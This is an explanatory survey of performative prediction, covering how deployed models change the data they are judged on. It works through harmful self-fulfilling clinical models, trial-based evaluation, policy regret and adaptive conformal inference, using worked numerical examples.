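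Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models. If the app retrained on all past days instead of only the last one, its predictions would run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. They prove that choosing at random among the models from such a sequence is approximately stable for any distribution map if the learning method has low regret (its total loss stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight). A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces.

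### Why a stable model can be a poor choice

Stability is fairly easy to check. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) suggests collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is much harder to establish because it requires comparing how every model would perform on the data it would itself produce, and data from the deployed model alone aren't enough for that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

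Sometimes the stable model is also the optimal one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of predicted journey times. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 12, but each minute the forecast rises above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by 0.2 minutes. On a wet day, a forecast of 42 minutes would lead to a journey of 39.6 minutes. A forecast of 40 would be exactly right, so it is both stable and optimal.

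In other cases retraining leads to the worst choice available. Suppose a shop forecasts demand for a product and sets its shelf space θ, between 0 and 1, equal to the forecast. If demand is z, the profit is zθ − θ²/2, so for any fixed demand the best amount of space is z. But customers tend to buy what they see, and demand is actually 0.75θ. With a full shelf, the shop records demand of 0.75 and earns 0.25. It then cuts the space to 0.75 and earns 0.14, records demand of 0.56, cuts the space again, and eventually stops displaying the product. Each cut is the best response to the demand just recorded, but the shop ends up earning nothing, with a perfectly accurate forecast of zero demand.

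The shop's sensitivity, ε, is 0.75, which is low enough for retraining to converge because β and γ are both 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the maximum of the performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which here are 0.5 and 1. A stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum even when the performative risk has a shape that makes it easy to optimise.

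Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the largest change in loss for each unit of change in the data. The two are therefore close when performative effects are weak. For the shop, L is 1 and the limit is 1.5, which is wider than the whole range of possible shelf space. The shop could discover its mistake only by displaying more of the product than it would based on its forecast.

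### Drift, gaming and self-fulfilling forecasts

Performativity is one of several causes of distribution shift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast it with ordinary drift such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, which would happen whatever model the hospital used.

Drift caused by a model's own predictions, called performative drift, can look identical in a stream of data to drift from other causes. A standard drift detector can show that the distribution has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a detector designed to distinguish the two, and tests it partly by adding performative drift to three datasets.

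In strategic gaming, people change the facts recorded about them to get a better prediction. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performativity. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants can change features such as their number of open credit lines, but not their age. These changes don't affect whether they repay. Gaming is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performativity doesn't require manipulation. Drivers who avoid a predicted jam, for example, can make the prediction wrong when they are only trying to get home.

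Self-fulfilling forecasts are another special case. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. Forecasts can also be self-negating, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and prevents it with follow-up care. The first model would look more accurate than it is, and the second less accurate. In the coin example, ε is positive for self-fulfilling forecasts and negative for self-negating ones.

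In the twentieth century, social scientists including Robert Merton, Oskar Morgenstern and Herbert Simon debated whether anyone could predict events that the predictions themselves influence. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. The navigation app illustrates one possible reason. Its forecast probability of a jam settles near 50% and the road jams on about half of all days, so the forecasts match the frequency of jams but don't help drivers much.

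### Learning from people who react

The results so far mostly concern whole populations. An agency might instead try a model on a sample of people and want to know how well it will work for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much a model's performance can differ between the sample and the population when either or both react to predictions.

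One bound on the error in this setting adds a performative term, which accounts for the predictions' effect on the data, to the usual sampling error. This term grows with the share of sampled people whose data change after the predictions. A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but the performative term approaches zero only if that share does too. With repeated retraining, the term can grow exponentially if the data and the model respond strongly enough to each other. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the system does well in the trial but fails at full launch.

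Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and supposed that job centres had used a model to decide who received training. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people (3%) had changed. With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the population would be at most 0.30 higher than its loss on the changed sample. Sampling error contributes only 0.01 of this. That margin is wide, since a model that gave everybody a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

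They then simulated training for between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people, assuming everyone who received it found work. The limit grew as more people received training. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

The trade-off concerns what can be guaranteed without knowing how people will react, so the model's actual error need not rise. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, stronger predictions change the coins more but also make them easier to predict. The paper advises keeping the model that was fitted before anyone reacted and using later data only to estimate how many people will react. This gives the tightest guarantee, but not necessarily the lowest error. Retraining lowered the coin model's error from 0.194 to 0.188.

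The guarantees also assume that the sample is random. A trial in Bavaria would meet this assumption only if job seekers there were representative of job seekers across Germany. The employment records don't include any real predictions, so they can't show how far the model's loss would have differed from the limit.

### Testing for an effect before deployment

A lender can't tell whether its predictions affect defaults by checking whether applicants with high predicted risk default more often, because an accurate model would produce that pattern even if its predictions had no effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random while collecting the data, before training a model. The groups that receive different predictions are then alike on average, so a significant difference in their outcomes shows that the predictions had an effect.

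They also estimate how many people the test needs. If a good outcome has probability α₀ under one prediction and α₁ under the other, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

for a test at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the lender labels approved applicants as low or high risk at random, and charges the high-risk group more. If the higher rate cuts repayment from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 336 borrowers per group. If it cuts repayment only to 89%, the number rises to about 7,200. Even these figures are optimistic. At that size, the expected result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires roughly twice as many borrowers.

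Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where the available sample is too small. In their simulations, such regions occurred even with 10,000 people per group when the two probabilities were nearly equal. This limitation is serious in medicine, where it could be unethical to act on random predictions for even a few patients.

A test on real data used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. The position served as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and in repeated samples of 100,000 records the test detected it only 52% of the time. Since a position on a page isn't a forecast, this result is better evidence for the statistical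 method than for how people respond to predictions.

A negative result is also hard to interpret because the basic test compares averages, so it would miss the effect of a prediction that helped some people and harmed others equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that the test can reveal performativity but can't rule it out. The test would probably also miss collective effects. If an app sent jam warnings to a random half of drivers, both halves would face the same traffic, even if the warnings had cleared the road.

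### When the map is unknown or changing

Developers rarely know the distribution map. They can retrain without it, but the convergence guarantee holds only if the map's sensitivity is below γ/β, which data from a single model can't establish. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee needs no limit on sensitivity, but it covers only stability, which may be of little use, as the shop found. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole map, which in practice means deploying models that may perform badly.

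A deeper objection concerns Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This is doubtful in lending. Applicants who restructured their debts to score better under last year's model will not undo the change when the lender replaces that model, and a recession would affect repayment under any model.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) deals with the first of these problems by letting the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed model. It extends the earlier convergence results to this setting, but the results still require that the rule for turning one distribution into the next does not change.

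Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside change. At time t, the data follow

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and αₜ is its share of the data. The stable model now moves over time, and retraining has to follow it. A larger outside share makes each round of retraining more effective. If half of the coins ignored predictions, for example, each round would cut the distance from the stable value to a tenth instead of a fifth. But if the outside part keeps changing, the retrained model is always responding to conditions that have just passed. Lee and Zrnic prove that its total extra loss, compared with the moving stable model, is at most proportional to its initial distance from that model plus the total distance the stable model travels.

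They tested this in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, with invented rules for how applicants respond to the model. When the outside part changed at random every round, retraining did better if that part's share shrank quickly, but when it stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share remained large. Both results match the theory, but the simulation was built to follow the equation above.

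That equation allows outside conditions to change but keeps people's reaction to any given model, D(θ), fixed. If applicants discover a new way to raise their scores, D changes. Lee and Zrnic suggest that their way of measuring performance could extend to any changing D, but they have not proved results for that case. A lender could repeat the random test every year to see whether reactions had changed, though each result would apply only to the applicants in that test.

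## Why accuracy after deployment does not show benefit

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a prediction model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. When a hospital rechecks a model's accuracy a year after adopting it, the model has already influenced the care of the patients it is tested on. Good accuracy on those patients therefore does not show that adopting the model was a good decision.

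Their results concern two standard measures. *Discrimination* is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. It is usually reported as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For survival predictions, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

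### A harmful model with a rising AUC

The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it doesn't improve survival for patients with slow-growing ones.

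Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour:

| | Before: treat everyone | After: treat slow-growing tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of predicting death for fast-growing tumours and survival for slow-growing ones | 60% | 70% |

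Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the higher prediction and the share of deaths that come from the other group. Before deployment, both shares are 300/500, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, they are 300/400 and 400/600, so the AUC rises to 0.71.

The 100 extra deaths all occur among patients the model had already rated as less likely to survive, so they make its ranking look better. The centre should have treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours. Average survival would have stayed at 50%, and 500 patients would have avoided the side effects. But the AUC would have stayed at 0.60, well below its value under the harmful policy.

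### Reading a change in AUC

The theorem covers a deliberately simple setting. Patients either get the treatment or don't, and the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, which divides them into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the one group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

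Only one group's treatment therefore changes. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move in the direction that the model's ranking implied, and falls if they move the other way. Whether a rise is good news depends on which group it was:

| Doctors use the model to | Earlier policy | Treatment changes for patients with | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Worse prospects | Harm | Benefit |
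| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Better prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Better prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Worse prospects | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even an excellent validation study can't show that the new policy will help. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1.

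The verdict also depends on the comparator. Suppose another treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in both of two equal groups, and the model gives the stronger patients the better chance:

| Who gets the treatment | Stronger patients who survive | Weaker patients who survive | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Stronger patients only | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
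| Weaker patients only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Nobody | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.62 |

Treating only the stronger patients gives the highest AUC. Under that policy, 100 more patients per 1,000 die than before if the hospital used to treat everyone, and 100 fewer die if it used to treat nobody. Just as many patients would survive if the hospital treated only the weaker ones, but the model would then seem worthless.

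Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table as a way to work out whether a model did harm after a hospital deployed it without proper evaluation. They do not recommend it as a test for new models. Even for models already deployed, its use is limited, because many hospitals will have treated only some patients before they had a model, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### What lasting calibration implies

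The cancer centre could have noticed the harm by checking calibration. Its model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived. If a model was calibrated on the earlier records and nothing else has changed, this gap equals the effect of the new policy on that group:

s₁(x) − s₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)].

Here s₀(x) and s₁(x) are the survival rates in group x before and after deployment. The policies before and after deployment, π₀ and π₁, are 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if they don't. Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's potential outcomes with and without treatment, and each equals 1 if the patient survives. For fast-growing tumours, the right-hand side is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2.

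The paper's second theorem follows from this equation. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its predictions equal both s₀ and s₁, so the left-hand side is zero in each group. So for each group, either doctors did not change its treatment or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

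That seems too strong, because the theorem concerns only the outcome the model predicts. The cancer centre's original aim was to reduce overtreatment. If it had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

The theorem also relies on each group having its own prediction. A model with many features may give the same 50% chance of survival to two different kinds of patient. If the two kinds are equally common, and the new policy raises survival by 10 points for one and lowers it by 10 points for the other, the model will remain calibrated while half of these patients are worse off. An outside improvement, such as better nursing, could hide harm in a similar way.

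Retraining can restore calibration without undoing the harm. A retrained model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance, and the centre would keep denying them radiotherapy, so the model would be performatively stable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives 9% to a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on deaths like this one, the model predicts 0% for such patients. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it.

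### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-negating forecast can be useful and still look like a mistake. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent it with fluids and a steroid. The records then look the same as they would after a false alarm.

Suppose the model gives warnings for 500 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60% of these 500 and 20% of the others would develop low blood pressure, which makes 400 cases and an AUC of 0.71. If treatment cuts the rate among the patients with warnings to 10%, there will be 150 cases, but the AUC will fall to 0.40, which is worse than chance. A manager who judged the model by its AUC would switch off a system that prevents 250 cases per 1,000 patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial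 self-defeating".

Successful treatment can also mislead developers before deployment, because it has already shaped the records they learn from. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to predict death within 24 hours from a single fact about each patient. Age predicted death far better than haemoglobin level, which did no better than chance. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat, but they cannot treat age.

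This experiment was intentionally crude and did not measure how much of the difference was due to treatment, but the concern behind it is reasonable. A model trained on such records may learn to identify the patients who will die whatever doctors do, instead of those doctors could save.

### An alert that saved lives

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. In one group, physicians received a warning when the risk was above a threshold. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

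Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, whose death rate fell by 31%. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts this at 7 lives saved per 100 high-risk patients. These figures imply that about 23% of high-risk patients died without the alert and 16% with it, so a "high risk" label came true less often when physicians could act on it.

About 10% of patients were above the threshold. If that share was the same in both groups, the high-risk label alone had an AUC of roughly 0.73 in the control group and 0.68 in the alert group. This calculation uses rounded results, but it suggests that the model was less accurate in the group where it saved lives. A hospital without a control group would have seen only the lower figure.

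The evidence of benefit is good but not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction in the death rate runs from 1% to 30%. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the alert reduced deaths. Several of them may also profit from sales of the system.

### Evaluating the intervention

Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should study these systems as interventions rather than mainly as prediction problems. A prediction can help people only if it changes a decision and the new decision leads to a better outcome. They cite a trial in which employment caseworkers received recommendations about which programme would most help each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so even perfect ones would have achieved little. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at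 Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

A model's benefit is the difference in policy value with and without it, which is −0.10 for the cancer centre. Few studies measure this difference. Of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three looked at what happened to patients after hospitals used the alerts.

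A randomised trial of the policy is the most direct way to test for benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster trials, which randomly assign caregivers to work with or without the model and compare outcomes for all their patients. One such trial, described in NEJM Journal Watch, tested a warning system based on nurses' records in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it.

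Trials can also reveal harm that other measures miss. Logan Ellis and colleagues discuss two trials in which alerts for sudden kidney injury changed how doctors treated patients but did not improve outcomes. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

The main drawbacks of trials are cost and delay. A trial can take several years, Balcarcel and colleagues note, and the model may be out of date by then. Staff can also undermine the random assignment. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), some hospital beds had screens that displayed each patient's predicted risk. The displays did not improve outcomes, but clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of those beds, and sicker patients tended to be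 moved in.

A before-and-after comparison is easier to run but harder to interpret. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studies a sepsis alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. Mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5% after deployment, and the paper estimates that it would have been 11.4% without the alert. But the rate before deployment was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen. That forecast adjusted for season and for how ill the patients were, and it may well be right, but nobody can check it against similar patients treated without the alert during the same period.

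Developers can also build models that predict the outcome under each treatment. For fast-growing tumours, a good model would give a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and doctors could use these predictions to decide whom to treat. Building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or records free of unobserved confounding. The cancer centre could not have learned both numbers from its own records, because it had treated everyone.

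Hospitals should at least record which treatments patients received after each prediction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that accuracy and AUC will be biased after deployment unless evaluators adjust for how likely each patient was to receive treatment. Checking the model only on untreated patients is simpler but can leave few patients to check. If doctors treat 450 of the 500 patients with a low-blood-pressure warning, only 50 remain, and an event rate of 60% among them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Those 50 may also differ from the treated patients, for example because they looked well, so the hospital would need to record why doctors left them untreated.

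The problem gets worse as doctors trust the model more, because they will leave fewer high-risk patients untreated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to study how too much trust can make it take longer to discover that a model has deteriorated.

### Accuracy as a cheap alarm

Monitoring accuracy is still worthwhile because it might reveal a broken data feed or a change in the patient population long before a trial could finish, and it needs little beyond the predictions and outcomes that a hospital usually stores anyway. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring even for models that have been shown to help patients, because patients and medical practice change.

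The hospital should monitor more than AUC and treat any alarm as a reason to investigate. An alarm triggered only by a falling AUC would have missed the change at the cancer centre and gone off when the low-blood-pressure warnings succeeded. Comparing predicted and actual outcomes in each risk group would have detected both changes and shown their direction. Survival with fast-growing tumours was half of what the model predicted, and low blood pressure after a warning was one-sixth as common as predicted. The hospital could then check whether treatment had changed at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that when doctors closely follow a model's recommendations, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success.

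The Epic Sepsis Model shows why the investigation should include patient outcomes. Its accuracy was poor in an external test, but Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomised project at another hospital in which patients whose care used the model spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. That result comes from one hospital and may not hold elsewhere, but a hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy would not have known to test for this benefit.

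## Guarantees that do not assume a stable environment

Most claims about how well a hospital's model will work next month depend on an assumption about change, for example that it will be slow or seasonal. Some guarantees need no such assumption and hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has chosen to make the system fail. However, these guarantees mostly concern averages over many past rounds.

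### Forecast, observe, score, repeat

In *prequential* evaluation, developed by Philip Dawid, a forecaster takes each case in turn, states a probability, observes the outcome and receives a score. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* contrasts this with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of a dataset and predicts it from the rest. A prequential forecaster predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones.

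Under Dawid's *prequential principle*, evaluators look only at the forecasts and outcomes, not at how the forecaster produced them. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) gives his example of a Chicago weather forecaster, whose record of 2,820 forecasts between 1972 and 1976 is enough to show that they were well calibrated. *Prequential probability* (2009) describes a test in which a gambler bets against the forecasts. If the gambler can become enormously rich while risking only one dollar, the forecasts were poor.

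Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*. It also excludes hypothetical outcomes that nobody observed, as *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) points out. This exclusion suits weather forecasts, which don't affect whether it rains, but is less suitable for a lender, who also needs to know whether declined applicants would have repaid.

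Good calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) discusses proofs, the first by Foster and Vohra, that a forecaster who randomises can be nearly calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about its causes. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't always manage this, because an opponent who can predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Randomising prevents the opponent from knowing which side of 50% the next forecast will fall on.

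### External regret

*External regret* applies the same round-by-round scoring to decisions. It is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

external regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

Here aₜ is the action in round t and ℓₜ(a) is the loss that action a would have brought in that round. Suppose a delivery van can take the motorway or the back roads, and the driver learns each evening how long both took:

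| Minutes | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 180 |
| Back roads | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| Driver's route | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 190 |

The driver's external regret is 10 minutes, or 2 minutes a day. Picking the faster route every day would have taken 160 minutes, but external regret doesn't use that figure as its benchmark.

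Some learning methods can keep external regret low for any sequence of losses. One is EXP3, which picks actions at random, favours those that have done well, and uses only the loss of the action it took. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites an upper bound of √(7Tk log k) on its expected regret over T rounds, with k actions and losses between 0 and 1. For two actions, the bound is about 0.10 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over 100,000.

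The formula holds each day's traffic fixed. It assumes that Tuesday's motorway journey would have taken 50 minutes even if the driver had used the motorway on Monday too. This is reasonable for one van, but not for a navigation app that directs half the city's drivers.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues let the loss in each round depend on the whole history of actions, fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). External regret then compares the decision-maker with

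minₐ Σₜ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a).

In this comparison, the environment reacts to the actions the decision-maker really took, while the decision-maker somehow plays a different one in secret. *Policy regret* replaces it with what would have happened if the alternative had been in force from the start:

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ fₜ(a, …, a).

Suppose a clinic gives all its patients the same antibiotic each month. A month of B breeds bacteria that resist both drugs, and a month of A lets them die out:

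| Failures per 100 patients | After a month of A | After a month of B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic gives A | 50 | 70 |
| Clinic gives B | 30 | 60 |

B does better in both columns. Suppose the clinic treats 100 patients a month and switches to B after a month of A. Over the next year, it will have 30 + 11 × 60 = 690 failures. External regret compares this with the 820 failures that A would have produced under the same resistance, so the clinic's external regret is zero. But if the clinic had used A all year, it would have had 600 failures. Its policy regret is therefore 90, and rises by 10 with each further month of B.

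A short trial would not reveal the mistake. In the first month of A, 70 patients would fail instead of 60, and the clinic would probably switch back.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even achieve low external regret by making the alternatives worse. If an action always triggers a response that makes every option bad in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it will have low external regret, because the other actions would have done little better in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts.

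No method can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment that responds only to the learner's first action. If that action is y, every later round has a loss of 1, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every round has a loss of 0. When there are two possible actions, the learner has at least a one-half probability of starting with one of them, and the environment can use that action as y. The expected policy regret is then at least about half the number of rounds. External regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss in each round. A regulator that permanently bans a firm after its first offence would be an environment of this kind.

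Guarantees become possible again if the environment responds only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds and treats the block's average loss as one observation. In the clinic's case, six-month blocks would be just long enough for A to look better than B. A would average 53 failures per 100 patients after a switch from B, and B would average 55 after a switch from A. With three-month blocks, the averages would be 57 and 50, and B would still look better.

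This approach learns slowly. For EXP3 with blocks, the main term of the bound is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With two actions and a memory of one round, this term allows an average policy regret of 0.43 per round over 1,000 rounds, or 83 years at the clinic. Arora and colleagues did not prove that the bound is the best possible, so better methods may exist.

### Adaptive conformal inference

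Many systems forecast a range instead of choosing an action. A hospital might want a daily forecast range that contains the next day's admissions 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* builds such a range from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts were within 12 admissions of the truth, the range is the new forecast plus or minus 12. This works when past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but it can fail when conditions change.

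Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and αₜ the rate used to set today's range, which is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. With errₜ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next range, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

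The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the method gives an infinite range, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty and certain to miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since αₜ is just its starting value plus all the corrections so far, hits and misses must nearly balance at nine to one:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

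With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 250 trading days, about a year, the bound is 72 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing. The bound falls to one percentage point only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the ranges more erratic.

The method did much better than this bound in tests. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and found that coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% for all of them. A version without the correction clearly failed for four, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method also stayed close to 90% when they replayed the 2020 American presidential election county by county from east to west. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two domains.

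### How useless ranges can reach 90%

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that nobody can guarantee coverage at each step for an arbitrary sequence, so researchers aim for coverage on average over time. A method can easily meet that target without learning anything. For 90% coverage, the "Trivial Predictor" in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) ignores the data and gives an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

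The misses can also cluster in one period. In an example from *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), the forecaster gives the widest possible range for the first 90% of rounds and the narrowest for the rest. A hospital using this method for 1,000 days would have perfect coverage for the first 900 and almost none for the last 100.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish between the gap separating average coverage from its target and the average size of the daily gaps. The trivial predictor's average coverage is exactly the 90% target, so the first measure is zero. But its coverage on any given day is either 100%, which is 10 points too high, or 0%, which is 90 points too low. Because coverage is 100% on 90% of days, the daily gaps average 18 points.

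Evaluators can catch this hedging by checking coverage separately for each width of range. The trivial predictor would fail because its infinite ranges have 100% coverage and its empty ones have none. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that this stricter standard is essentially equivalent to having low *swap regret*, which is external regret calculated separately for each choice, over the rounds in which the learner made it. They also confirm that low external regret alone doesn't guarantee coverage when the data can follow any sequence.

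Holding long-run coverage very close to 90% can make individual ranges worse. Over 10,000 independent rounds, ideal 90% ranges would miss about 1,000 times, give or take 30. A method that must keep the total within 5 of 1,000 has to cancel this random variation by widening ranges after a run of misses and narrowing them after a run of hits, even when the environment has not changed.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) finds that if the permitted deviation from 90% shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can satisfy the limit on every sequence and still match the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data. If the permitted deviation shrinks faster than that, the method's ranges must get worse on stable data.

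Stronger guarantees are possible with some assumptions about change. Liang and colleagues assume that observations are independent and that their distribution changes N times over T days. Their method recalibrates when it detects drift. Its average daily gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)/T), and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A hospital whose conditions changed three times in 10,000 days could expect fairly reliable ranges on most days. If conditions changed every week, more data would not shrink the gap.

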